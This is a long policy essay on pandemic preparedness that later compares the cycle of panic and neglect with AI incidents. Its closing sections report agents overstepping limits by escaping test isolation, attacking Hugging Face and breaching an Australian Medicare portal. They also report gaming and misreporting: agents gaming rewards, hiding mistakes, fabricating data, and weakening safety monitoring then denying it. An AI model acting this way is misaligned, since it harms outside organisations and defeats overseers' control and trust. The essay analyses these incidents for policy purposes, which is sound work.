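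The criticism of 2009 may have made these decisions easier, especially for the FFP2 masks, which began to disappear soon afterwards. But fear of looking foolish in 2010 does not easily explain why France kept three-quarters of a billion surgical masks for seven years and then removed them. Deroche and colleagues blame the shortage on the decisions themselves. Criticism may therefore partly explain why France ran down its stock, but nobody has proved that it does.

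Restoring the stock of surgical masks to a billion in October 2018 would have cost €27 million. During the crisis, it cost €450 million. As in the stockpile example, buying early made sense on price alone if the chance of needing the masks before they expired was above 6% (27 ÷ 450). At 3% a year, the chance over five years is about 14%. This comparison omits storage costs, but also the harm to nurses who worked without masks.

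### The American N95 stockpile

The United States ran out of masks because it did not replace the ones it used. Starting in 2006, the government stockpiled about 100 million N95s with money from the influenza plan. It sent most of them to the states in 2009.

Sources differ on how many were released. The Press Democrat's *Face masks in the national stockpile have not been substantially replenished* gives 85 million. CBS News' *Face mask shortage in stockpile becomes political issue in election year* reports a first release of more than 39 million and a second of 59.5 million, for a total of at least 98.5 million. The lower figure fits better with what was left. In early 2020 the stockpile held about 12 million usable N95s and another 5 million that had expired, though later accounts put the usable number nearer 13 million. Dinerstein's figure of 35 million appears to come from Robert Kadlec,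 an HHS official who mistakenly gave that number to a Senate committee and had to be corrected.

Officials were repeatedly advised to restock. The trade association for makers of protective equipment asked for "immediate action" in mid-2009 and warned of significant shortages in another pandemic. The association of state health officials repeated the advice in a federally funded report in 2010. The trade association wanted to sell masks, but the state officials had no such motive.

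The stockpile's managers had about $600 million a year and chose to spend it mainly on drugs and vaccines for other threats, including anthrax and smallpox. Nicole Lurie, who oversaw the stockpile at HHS from 2009 to 2017, told CBS News that the government was also trying to develop better, reusable masks before buying more. A colleague said that ordinary N95s were already on the market, so officials thought they could buy them quickly in a crisis. Smallpox vaccine was not available that way, so it made some sense to stockpile it first.

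This strategy of waiting for the first signs of trouble could work only if somebody acted on those signs and masks were still available when every other country wanted them. Neither condition held. Lurie said that the time to start buying was late December 2019 or early January 2020, but HHS did not announce its plan to buy 500 million masks until around the beginning of March. Crimson Contagion had shown that masks would not be available then, and the 2009 warnings had already made that risk clear. Not restocking was therefore an error of acting too late, though there was a reasonable argument for it.

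Restocking another 100 million masks would not have protected the whole country, but it could have protected many hospital staff during the worst three months. HHS estimated that a severe pandemic would require 3.5 billion masks, so a full stockpile would have covered less than 3% of the need. However, the stock only had to last until factories caught up, and by June American factories could make 180 million a month. At the height of the first wave, the 170 medical centres of the Department of Veterans Affairs were using 250,000 N95s a day, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Much-needed supplies for responding to COVID-19 remain limited*. At that rate, 100 million masks would have supplied them for 400 days.

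### Why the warnings did not hold attention

Fading memory is the usual explanation, and some evidence supports it. Brookings' *Preparing for pandemics such as coronavirus* (2020) cites 75 episodes between the 1930s and 2000s in which malaria came back after a country had controlled it. In most of them, policymakers had withdrawn funding because the disease seemed beaten. The article also measures donor spending on "global functions", work that helps many countries at once, such as vaccine research and pandemic preparedness.

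| Year | Donor spending on global functions | Share of all donor health funding |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | $5.9 billion | 23% |
| 2015 | $7.3 billion | 29% |
| 2017 | $7.0 billion | 24% |

The neglect phase looks milder in these figures than Brookings's account of panic followed by neglect implies. Spending fell by only 4% and was still 19% higher than before Ebola. The share fell almost back to where it started, but mainly because donors were spending more on health in general. However, the figures cover much besides pandemics, so they could hide a sharper fall in preparedness money.

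Fading memory also can't explain which supplies governments kept. In late 2019, HHS added $170 million for smallpox vaccine and $169 million for anthrax antibiotics. The last natural case of smallpox was in 1977 and the anthrax letters were in 2001, while the flu pandemic that had used up the masks was only ten years earlier. If officials had been forgetting old threats, smallpox should have been the first to go. Competition for a fixed budget explains this better, since officials put products they believed they could not get any other way ahead of masks.

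Politicians also had little to gain from prioritising preparedness. Dinerstein summarises Tabarrok's argument that voters can't easily judge how ready a government is, so they reward spending they can see. A 2009 study of natural disasters by the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that American voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending but not for preparedness spending, even though each dollar spent on preparedness saved about $15 in later damage. Pandemics are rarer than floods and hurricanes, so the political reward for preparing for them is probably weaker still.

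A comparison between France and the United States counts against the last explanation, that false alarms had used up people's trust. French critics accused their government of buying too much in 2009, while the main complaint in the United States that autumn was that too little vaccine had arrived too late. American officials therefore had no reason to fear looking alarmist about H1N1, yet they still let the masks run out. The 1976 fiasco also didn't stop Congress from paying for the influenza plan 30 years later. Loss of trust may have added to the neglect in France, but budgets and elections were enough to cause neglect without any false alarm.

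### Did prepared countries do better?

All this assumes that preparation would have helped, but the first large test was discouraging. In a 2022 *Lancet* study of 177 countries, researchers compared scores on the Global Health Security Index and similar measures with estimated infections and the share of infected people who died, up to September 2021. They adjusted for factors that governments could not quickly change, such as the age of the population. Neither outcome had a meaningful link with the preparedness scores.

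Countries where people trusted the government, and especially where they trusted one another, had fewer infections. If the link was causal, raising trust in other people everywhere to at least Denmark's level would have prevented about 40% of the world's infections, and doing the same for trust in government would have prevented about 13%. But the study only observed countries as they were, so other differences between them could explain the link. For example, people in well-run, fairly equal societies may trust each other and also find it easier to stay at home when they are ill. The study left most of the difference in infection rates between countries unexplained.

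Such comparisons are difficult because prepared countries can look worse than they are. Suppose two countries each lose 1,000 people per million. One has good laboratories and records 900 of those deaths, while the other records 200. The better-prepared country's official death rate is then four and a half times as high. Prepared countries also tend to be rich and to have more old people, who were far more likely to die of COVID-19.

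In 2023 Jorge Ledesma and colleagues addressed both problems in *BMJ Global Health*. They used excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times, which include deaths among people who were never tested. They then compared each country's total with what its age structure would predict. By this measure, countries with higher index scores did have fewer deaths. The United States was still an outlier, with the highest score and a poor result.

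The *Lancet* group had also adjusted for age and used estimated infections instead of official counts, so these corrections may not fully explain the disagreement. The two groups also measured different outcomes. Preparedness might have slightly reduced both infections and the risk of dying from one, with each effect too small to detect alone but the combined effect visible in total deaths. But some of Ledesma's co-authors had helped create the index, and in many poor countries excess deaths are themselves estimates from statistical models. If those models assume that countries with weak health systems lost more people, part of the link between preparedness and fewer deaths comes from that assumption.

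The later study is the better test of whether preparation saved lives, and it suggests that, on average, preparation did. The American result shows that a country's score can be only loosely related to what its government does. Countries scored points for laboratories, plans and stockpiles, and the United States had many of these. According to GAO's *Biodefense* (2021), the main federal agencies had drawn up a range of response plans for biological incidents. But a plan doesn't help until somebody decides to use it, as Lurie's system for buying masks showed. The index did reflect one weakness, ranking the United States near the bottom for access to healthcare.

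If trust prevented as many infections as these findings suggest, a government that loses trust by overreacting to a false alarm could do more damage than one that lets its masks expire. However, nobody has shown that the alarms of 1976 or 2009 lowered trust by anything close to the difference between Denmark and a typical country.

### Research that was ready in time

The clearest success was in vaccine research. Chinese scientists published the genetic code of the new coronavirus on 11 January 2020, and American researchers had designed a vaccine two days later. Testing took almost all of the following year, as Dinerstein explains. The researchers could design the vaccine quickly because scientists had already studied SARS and MERS, two related diseases that appeared in 2002 and 2012, and knew that a vaccine should target the spike protein on the surface of the virus.

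The coronavirus spike protein changes shape when it meets a cell, so a vaccine based on the wrong shape would teach the immune system to recognise the wrong target. By 2017 researchers working on MERS had found that two small changes to the protein held it in the right shape, and several COVID-19 vaccines used the same changes. The Pfizer and Moderna vaccines also depended on messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman had shown in 2005 how to alter mRNA so that it would not set off a harmful immune reaction.

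This preparation was cheap. A 2023 *BMJ* study found that the American government put about $337 million into research behind the mRNA vaccines before the pandemic, compared with more than $31 billion once it began. Another group estimated that COVID-19 vaccines of all kinds prevented between 14 and 20 million deaths in their first year. The early research can't be credited with saving all of those lives, because scientists would have found some vaccine eventually and several successful ones used older methods. But if it brought vaccination forward by even a few months, it was worth far more than it cost.

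Some of the money came from the panic over Ebola, which led governments and charities to launch the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations in 2017. Its purpose was to fund vaccines against diseases that companies had little reason to work on. It supported a MERS vaccine at the University of Oxford, and in 2020 the Oxford team adapted the same method to COVID-19. The burst of funding after Ebola faded, as Brookings found, but the scientific results remained useful. A published method for stabilising a protein needs no storage or replacement, unlike masks, which expire after a few years and have to be bought again.

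Some research was also neglected. A team in Texas led by Peter Hotez had developed a SARS vaccine and was ready to test it in people by 2016, but could not raise the money because SARS had disappeared. The vaccine might not have worked against COVID-19, but scientists would still have learned something from the trials about how safe and effective a coronavirus vaccine could be, several years before the pandemic.

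## Pandemic preparedness after COVID-19

COVID-19 killed about seven million people by official counts and about 28 million by estimates of excess deaths. It should have ended the cycle of panic and neglect, if any outbreak could. In 2021 and 2022 governments announced preparedness programmes worth tens of billions of dollars but funded only a small part of them. They did better at changing existing rules and at keeping some of the vaccine capacity they had built. *As Global Pandemic Approach Flounders, Experts Offer Blueprint To Protect All Citizens* (Cullinan, 2026) suggests that other crises had made leaders less willing to prepare.

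### What the White House asked for and what Congress paid

In September 2021, President Biden's science adviser, Eric Lander, presented a plan to prepare the United States for viruses from any family. The White House's *American Pandemic Preparedness* (2021) set a target of designing, testing and reviewing a vaccine within 100 days of recognising a threat, compared with 314 days for COVID-19. Factories would make enough doses for every American within 130 days. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Call by Office of Science and Technology Policy Director* (2021), Lander put the cost at $65.3 billion over seven to ten years and asked for at least $15 billion immediately.

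The economic case was strong. The White House estimated that COVID-19 had cost the country $16 trillion, including the value of lost lives and health, and considered what would follow if such a pandemic came every 20 years. At that rate, the chance of at least one in ten years is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The plan would then pay for itself by preventing about 1% of the damage:

65.3 ÷ (0.4 × 16,000) ≈ 1%

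Even if the White House had overstated the damage tenfold, preventing a tenth of it would have been enough.

Lander told reporters he was "very optimistic" about the first $15 billion. It was to come from the Build Back Better Act, a budget bill that Democrats could pass without Republican votes. The first House version included $15.8 billion for pandemic preparedness, but by November only $3 billion was left, according to KFF's *Public Health Infrastructure and Pandemic Preparedness Provisions* (2021). The whole bill had shrunk by half and its preparedness money by 81%. The Hill's *Critics say Congress falling short on pandemic preparedness* gives $10 billion instead of $3 billion, probably because it includes $7 billion for health departments.

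The Senate never passed the bill. Democrats revived its climate provisions in the Inflation Reduction Act in August 2022, but not its pandemic funding. So they could still agree on a large spending law, and preparedness was one of the things they gave up to pass it.

In March 2022, the White House tried again, asking for $88.2 billion over five years in *The Biden Administration's Historic Investment in Pandemic Preparedness and Biodefense* (2022). Less than two weeks earlier, Congress had dropped money for fighting COVID-19 itself from a spending law, and it didn't approve the $88.2 billion either. That September, the National Science and Technology Council's *First Annual Report on Progress Towards Implementation of AP3* (2022) described substantial work under the 2021 plan but said all five parts needed more investment.

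In December 2022 Congress raised the CDC's annual budget by $760 million, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Omnibus Bill Throws More Money at CDC, Does Not Reform It*. If the CDC had kept that increase for five years and spent all of it on pandemics, the total would have been less than 5% of the White House's request. The National Institutes of Health got a larger increase, about $2.5 billion, but for medical research of every kind.

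Republicans replied that earlier bills had already provided billions, as Axios' *Congress' pandemic prep effort receives mixed reviews* (2022) reported. In 2023 the administration was indeed able to move $5 billion in unspent emergency money to better COVID-19 vaccines, and state and local health departments still had billions in 2025. But Congress had provided that money to fight COVID-19 alone, and it would run out.

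### The Pandemic Fund and HERA

Donors set up the Pandemic Fund at the World Bank in 2022 to help poorer countries pay for laboratories, disease monitoring and health workers. By about the end of 2025, it had raised $3.1 billion and was still seeking another $1 billion. The White House had wanted the United States alone to give $4.5 billion. Even if donors had paid all $3.1 billion in a single year, it would have covered only about a fifth of the $15 billion annual shortfall that the UN now estimates.

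The European Commission created the Health Emergency Preparedness and Response Authority (HERA) in September 2021. Its annual budget fell from €1.28 billion to €0.36 billion in four years, but HERA received most of the promised money. It used some of this money on a measure that should last, signing contracts with vaccine makers in 2023 to reserve capacity for up to 325 million doses a year in an emergency.

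| Programme | Requested or promised | Delivered |
|---|---|---|
| US plan, 2021 | $65.3 billion over 7–10 years, at least $15 billion of it at once | None of the $15 billion |
| US budget request, 2022 | $88.2 billion over five years | Not approved; CDC's yearly budget rose by $0.76 billion |
| Pandemic Fund | About $4 billion, counting what it still sought | $3.1 billion |
| HERA, 2022–2027 | €4.5–6 billion, depending on the source | €3.6 billion in the first four budgets |

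### An empty office and cancelled vaccines

Congress was more willing to change the law than to spend money. The PREVENT Pandemics Act of December 2022 combined ideas from 41 bills and 35 senators (Sekar, 2023, *PREVENT Pandemics Act (P.L. 117-328, Division FF, Title II)*). It covered genetic sequencing, epidemic forecasting and the national stockpile, and it created a White House office to coordinate the agencies during a pandemic. Tom Frieden, a former CDC director, welcomed the law but worried that people would think Congress had finished dealing with pandemics until the next one.

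The office had 15 staff at its peak in 2024. NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely* reports that the office was empty by mid-2025 and describes the biosecurity expert Gerald Parker as its last head. But Think Global Health reports that Parker worked for the National Security Council and that President Trump never appointed a director, although the law required the office to exist. In July 2026 the White House assigned one official to the office to help with several ongoing outbreaks, including an Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo that was on course to become the largest ever recorded.

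The Trump administration also cut programmes that already had funding. In March 2025 the health department (HHS) tried to take back $11.4 billion from state and local health departments. Twenty-three states sued, and by late August they had recovered almost 80% of their share, according to KFF's *HHS Public Health Policy Actions Under the Trump Administration 2025-2026* (2025). The other states, most of them led by Republicans, did not get theirs back. In May HHS revoked Moderna's nearly $600 million contract to develop a bird flu vaccine, as The Cancer Letter's *HHS halts nearly $500M in mRNA-related vaccine contracts* reports.

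In August HHS began to wind down 22 more mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *HHS Cancels mRNA Vaccine Projects Worth About $500 Million* (2025). That is more than the government had spent before the pandemic on the research behind the mRNA vaccines. ABC News' *RFK Jr. cancels at least $500M in mRNA vaccine funding* (2025) reported that companies could finish some late-stage work but that HHS would start no new mRNA projects.

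HHS argued that mRNA vaccines don't work well against respiratory infections such as COVID-19 and flu. Vaccinated people do still catch COVID-19, but in two CDC studies from late 2022, an updated booster was 57% effective at keeping people out of hospital, and 84% effective among people aged 65 and over, compared with no vaccination. Preventing severe illness and responding quickly matter most in a pandemic, and speed is the main advantage of mRNA. HHS put $500 million into a different approach, which uses whole inactivated viruses to try to protect against many strains at once. Trying this approach is reasonable, but HHS didn't have to give up mRNA vaccines to do it.

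Fading memory explains what happened in 2022 better than it explains the cuts of 2025. The officials who made those cuts remembered COVID-19 well, as a time of lockdowns and vaccine mandates. A White House spokesperson told NOTUS that the administration was applying the lessons of that "damaging" approach. Many Americans had concluded that the response itself was the disaster, so the pandemic did not teach everyone to prepare for the next one in the way advocates had assumed.

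### An agreement without its annex

WHO's members began negotiating a pandemic agreement in December 2021 and meant to finish by May 2024. They adopted it on 20 May 2025, but only by postponing the hardest part, an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous new pathogens, and in return, companies that used them would share the resulting vaccines, drugs and tests. The main text envisages that participating manufacturers will make 20% of their output available to WHO in a pandemic, at least half of it free, but the annex has to settle how this would work. No country can ratify the agreement until WHO's members agree on the annex (Sassmannshausen, 2026, *Treat Pandemic Preparedness As Strategic ‘Biodefence’, Industry And Health Leaders Urge*).

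The delay matters because work on a vaccine starts when somebody shares a virus or its genetic code, as Chinese scientists did in January 2020. A country that finds the next virus may hesitate to publish because it could face travel bans and be last in line for the vaccine. Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples in 2007 for this reason. WHO's members settled that dispute in 2011 by agreeing that companies that receive flu samples must sign contracts to give something in return, such as donated vaccine.

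Developing countries want similar contracts for other pathogens. Nearly every regional group that spoke when the eighth round of talks opened on 14 September 2026 raised the subject, according to *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026). Negotiators also disagreed about which pathogens the annex should cover and which laboratories and databases should take part. The round ended without consensus, though *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reported that positions had moved closer and that some delegates saw no reason to rush.

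Those delegates have a reasonable case. Poor countries have the most bargaining power before they promise to share pathogens, and a vague annex would be hard to fix later. But a pandemic could start while they wait. At the 3% yearly risk in the stockpile example, there is an almost 9% chance of one in the three years between the original deadline of May 2024 and the current target of May 2027, and ratification will take longer.

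The ninth round of talks, in November, did not produce an annex either. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* reports that governments then promised again to finish by May 2027. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that France's ambassador for global health, Anne-Claire Amprou, who had helped lead the original negotiations, joined the leadership of the talks that month. The United States, which has left WHO, is not part of the agreement.

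World leaders discussed pandemics at the UN on 25 September 2026 but couldn't adopt a joint declaration by consensus. On 12 October the General Assembly adopted it by 153 votes to three, with the United States, Israel and Argentina against and two countries abstaining. Cullinan (2026), in *With Only Three 'No' Votes, UN Adopts Political Declaration On Pandemic Preparedness*, reports that the American delegate objected to the declaration's language on reproductive health, its repeated references to "equity" and its mentions of agreements the United States hasn't joined.

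The lopsided vote is weak evidence of how much governments will do. An alliance of civil society groups welcomed the declaration but found few concrete or measurable commitments in its 64 clauses, so voting for it committed governments to very little. The American vote matters more than most of the 158 because the United States had been expected to provide so much of the funding.

### What lasted

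The clearest legal success came in June 2024, when WHO's members amended the International Health Regulations, the existing rules on how countries report and respond to outbreaks. The amendments took effect in most countries in September 2025, though the United States rejected them. They add a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and require each country to name an authority to carry out the rules. In its July draft of the declaration, the United Nations (2026) welcomed the amendments and described the world as "still insufficiently prepared".

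Some disease monitoring continued after the emergency too. The CDC began a national programme of testing sewage for the virus in September 2020 and set up a forecasting centre the following year. Congress included forecasting and sequencing in the PREVENT Pandemics Act. Vaccine makers kept their factories and knowledge of mRNA. After HHS stopped funding Moderna's bird flu vaccine, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, a vaccine funder created in response to the Ebola epidemic, agreed in December 2025 to help pay for the vaccine's final trial.

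At the World Health Summit in Berlin in October 2026, health officials and drug company executives urged governments to protect pandemic preparedness by treating it as "biodefence", a matter of national security rather than optional health spending. They had some reason to think this would work, since the United States kept buying smallpox vaccine and anthrax drugs while its masks ran out. But the 2021 plan had already made this argument by comparing its cost with the $20 billion a year that the country spends on missile defence, and Congress wasn't persuaded. The drug industry's trade association, which would gain from the extra orders, co-hosted the discussion.

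Defence funding would also leave much of what went wrong unaddressed, because a defence ministry might buy vaccines but is unlikely to pay for sick leave. A commission organised by the National University of Singapore and *The Lancet* studied 20 countries and found that efforts to protect people often failed because they lived in crowded homes, couldn't afford to stop working or couldn't get government help.

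### Why some measures lasted and others lapsed

The measures that lasted may have done so because they were ready before the crisis, because they had a regular budget, or because an institution looked after them.

| Measure | Prepared before 2020? | Regular budget? | Institution | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amended health regulations | Existing rules, new amendments | Yes, through WHO | WHO | In force in most countries |
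| HERA | No | Yes, but shrinking | European Commission | Active |
| Pandemic Fund | No | No, donations | World Bank | Active, short of money |
| White House pandemic office | Yes, in outline | Yearly | White House | One official assigned in July |
| American mRNA projects | Yes, much of the science | No, separate contracts | HHS | Mostly cancelled |
| Pandemic Agreement | No | No | WHO | Not in force |

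Early preparation explains the least about which efforts survived. In 2015 an expert commission recommended that the White House lead on biological threats, and President Obama set up a team there. The first Trump administration broke up the team in 2018, Biden restored it, and the second Trump administration let both the team and the newer office lose their staff. Having an institution in place didn't guarantee that efforts would survive either, because HHS itself cancelled the vaccine projects. A regular budget helped more, though HERA's budget still fell by almost three-quarters.

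The default outcome seems to matter most. The amended health regulations apply to every WHO member that doesn't reject them, while the Pandemic Agreement will apply only to countries that ratify it. HERA's manufacturing contracts run for years, but the Pandemic Fund has to keep asking donors for more money. A default offers weak protection when one official can change it, as happened with the mRNA contracts, and stronger protection when a court can intervene, as one did for the 23 states. Six cases with known outcomes can't prove this explanation, but it fits them better than the other three explanations do.

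### Were advocates ready?

Preparedness advocates had plenty of ideas in 2020. Beth Cameron, who worked on pandemic planning under Obama and Biden, told reporters that the White House's 2021 plan drew heavily on the earlier work. But advocates and their allies in government had no costed programme when Congress was spending most freely. Democrats passed a $1.9 trillion relief law in March 2021. The White House did not propose $30 billion for future pandemics until a few weeks later, and it published its detailed plan in September.

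The first $15 billion would have added less than 1% to the cost of the relief law. Congress might not have agreed, and the officials who might have written the proposal were busy with the vaccination campaign. But specialists had described the cycle of panic and neglect years before, so they had good reason to expect a short policy window. Leaving the long-term money for a later bill was an understandable mistake, but it meant waiting too long.

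Advocates did lobby once the proposal existed. Guarding Against Pandemics, a group funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, campaigned for the $30 billion until his company collapsed in November 2022. The Big Cities Health Coalition's *BCHC and Partners Urge Congress to Support $16 billion in Pandemic Preparedness* asked for a "down payment" in the Senate's version of Build Back Better. By then these groups were competing with every other cause in a shrinking bill.

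Advocates had more success with low-cost reforms, which is how the PREVENT Pandemics Act attracted senators from both parties. Senator Patty Murray, one of its two main sponsors, also had a bill to give public health departments $4.5 billion a year, which would have provided the regular funding that most of the other measures lacked. That bill needed ten Republican votes in an evenly divided Senate, but it had only Democratic co-sponsors.

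## AI incidents as warnings

Preparedness advocates lost part of their chance to change policy after COVID-19 because they had no costed programme ready. Many people in AI safety are counting on a similar chance. They expect governments to do little until an AI system causes visible harm, and they hope the harm will be small enough to recover from but alarming enough to prompt strong action. This hope was first seriously tested in 2026, when AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into the computers of several outside organisations.

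### What the hope depends on

A limited AI incident helps as a warning only if it comes before any catastrophe, people interpret it correctly, their response fits the larger danger, and the response lasts.

AI incidents might not provide a useful warning. AI might improve so quickly that no small incident comes before a serious one, or a system might behave well until it was powerful enough to misbehave successfully. An AI emergency could look at first like an ordinary outage or break-in, and investigators might take months to learn that AI had caused it. Governments might act forcefully against the wrong target, as the United States did after the September 11 attacks by invading Iraq, which had no part in them. The response might also fade as people become less afraid.

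Suppose each step has an 80% chance of succeeding if the earlier ones have. The chance that all four succeed is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Once a limited incident has happened, three steps remain and the chance rises to 0.8³, or about 51%. So even when each remaining step is likely to succeed, the odds of a strong, lasting response may be only about even.

### The argument from COVID-19

In 2022, effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, argued about whether a warning shot, an AI incident that alerts people to the danger, would change much. Pessimists thought it would not, and their main evidence was the response to COVID-19. One of them had advised others in early 2021 to treat pandemic policy as a practice run for AI. Their test case was gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen more dangerous or transmissible to study it.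 They argued that a ban should have been easy after a pandemic that had killed millions, because few researchers wanted to do this work and no large industry depended on it. Yet the American government kept funding the research, and Congress dropped the money for preparedness. AI companies, by contrast, have enormous sums at stake, and the case that AI could cause a catastrophe is harder to explain.

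Critics replied that COVID-19 was only one case. Governments had spent heavily to fix the year 2000 computer bug, helped to secure Soviet nuclear weapons after the Cold War and set up a system to track asteroids, all without a catastrophe to prompt them. Some critics also argued that the preparedness money was lost because its supporters, who knew enough people in the administration to get it proposed, had too little power to protect it from competing interests.

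The critics were right that one case can't settle the matter. Suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that governments neglect half of all such warnings (the hopeful view) or 90% of them (the pessimistic view). Neglect after COVID-19 should lower that person's confidence in the hopeful view from 50% to about 36% (0.5 ÷ 1.4). The pessimists' comparison between the two problems is harder to answer, because the dangers that governments handled well had no profitable industry behind them.

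Their test case has also changed since 2022. In May 2025, five years after the pandemic began, President Trump ordered a pause in federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. Many supporters of the pause believed that a laboratory leak had started the pandemic. A warning can therefore affect policy long after advocates have given up on it, but a response that takes five years would be of little use to anyone who expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

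The 2022 debate also raised the possibility that a warning could change what the leading companies do even if governments do nothing. This possibility matters more for AI than for pandemics. One participant cited a prediction market that gave only a 7% chance that some prominent event would make mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028, an estimate that now looks too low.

In the philosopher Roman Krznaric's theory, as Climate x AI summarises it, rapid and transformative change needs a crisis that destabilises the system, a disruptive movement that challenges the people in charge, and ideas ready to replace the old arrangements. American pandemic policy fits this theory well. There was a crisis and there were plenty of ideas, but no mass movement demanded measures such as building vaccine factories, and Congress passed only modest reforms. The theory is hard to prove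 wrong, though, because one can always blame a weak movement when a crisis leads to little change. Climate x AI argues that AI safety has plenty of ideas and has had something like a crisis, but lacks a broad movement.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The supposed crisis was an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of agents it meant to keep off the internet and apart from one another. The agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI*, an independent investigation by METR found that 1,206 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and that over 700 took part in the attack.

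In August, OpenAI published a long account of the attack, calling it a "warning shot" to the company and the world. OpenAI blamed four habits in its agents: earning rewards in ways nobody intended, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission and taking on one another's goals.

*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company failed to act on several smaller warnings in the weeks before the attack. Two employees had complained months earlier that nobody was monitoring the newest models properly during tests. Executives told them that testing had to move quickly to keep the models' release on schedule, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), carrying *New York Times* reporting. OpenAI says it takes every such report seriously. But if the employees'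 account is right, people with technical knowledge and direct access to the evidence put the release schedule ahead of it. Politicians have less knowledge and less access, so they are likely to need a much stronger warning before they act.

Others played the attack down. Climate x AI describes a familiar sequence in which an event shocks people, others offer a competing account of it, and the news moves on. Some countered that OpenAI had deliberately switched off the agents' guardrails for the test. That is a fair reason not to expect the same behaviour from a public chatbot, but it is less reassuring about OpenAI, which had removed one protection and relied on isolation instead.

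Another response was to blame people. Cris Thomas of the security company Semgrep told Muncaster that humans had designed the experiment, lowered the guardrails and kept going after the warning signs appeared. Thomas was criticizing stories about rogue AI, but his point supports regulation at least as well as those stories do, because a government can require a company to stop a test but can't punish an AI agent.

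OpenAI responded quickly. In August it paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). In September one of its research models gained limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Either the company had restarted training between the two incidents or the August pause had covered only part of its work. On 23 October Reuters reported that training had resumed, with tighter security and no internet access.

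OpenAI also cancelled the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in late September. *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety concerns* (Sunil, 2026) attributes the decision to problems the company found in its own tests of the model. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The Hugging Face attack may have led OpenAI to raise its standard for release, but the company might have held the model back without it.

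### The Medicare portal

Australians learned in September that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government website in June. The site publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and the agent opened both public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). The breach may also have affected three other government systems (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*).

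Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects of the breach minor, but he described it in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Kobie (2026) reports in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* that Albanese was especially angry that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to disclose the breach. Some of the delay was on the Australian side. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that revealed delays and worries in Canberra.

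The delay in disclosure matters more than the stolen files. For two months after the Hugging Face attack became public, people argued about whether it was a freak result of an unusual test, without knowing that another agent had already entered a government system. An incident can serve as a warning only if people hear about it, and in this case the company that had caused the incident also controlled much of the information about it.

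By November, the breach had prompted the government to plan stricter rules for AI, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Of the government measures that followed the 2026 incidents, this one has the most obvious cause, but it is still only a plan.

### Nineteen cases and how to count them

By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the *New York Times*' reporting, lists the kinds of misbehaviour. Agents tried to break into organisations, including American government websites, without being told to. They also hid their mistakes, made up data, tried to message other chatbots and posted files publicly without permission.

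Later in October, OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI suggested that this might be "benign" over-persistence but admitted that it had no satisfying explanation, ABC News reported. OpenAI handled this ambiguous case well by offering a harmless explanation without treating the matter as closed.

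OpenAI has disclosed a larger number of worrying incidents than its competitors, but Google, Meta and Anthropic have also reported that their systems left test environments and attacked other computers without the companies' knowledge. The difference in numbers is hard to interpret because an AI company that searches its records thoroughly will find more incidents than one that doesn't, just as countries with good laboratories recorded more of their COVID-19 deaths. If governments or customers punish companies for reporting more incidents, companies will have a reason to look less carefully.

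Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who led the *AI 2027* forecast and often criticises the company, told the *Times* that OpenAI's security was poor and that, separately, its training had made the models inclined to do dangerous things. He thought other companies were not much better.

Better isolation and monitoring address the security problem and would probably have stopped the Hugging Face attack. They do much less about models that keep pursuing a goal after meeting a barrier, and a more capable model could find gaps that today's models miss. OpenAI's list of four bad habits suggests that it understands this. But the steps it took before resuming training, as Reuters described them, were mostly about security, which is quicker to fix and easier for outsiders to check.

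### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, the AI business of SpaceX. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) calls the accord Washington's response to "the most alarming run" of AI safety failures so far. The one-page accord asks for four layers of control and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

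The timing suggests that a single incident was not enough. The Hugging Face attack had been public for about ten weeks by then, and the Medicare breach had become public only the week before. Reporters kept finding older incidents, so the story stayed in the news longer than the sequence in Climate x AI would predict.

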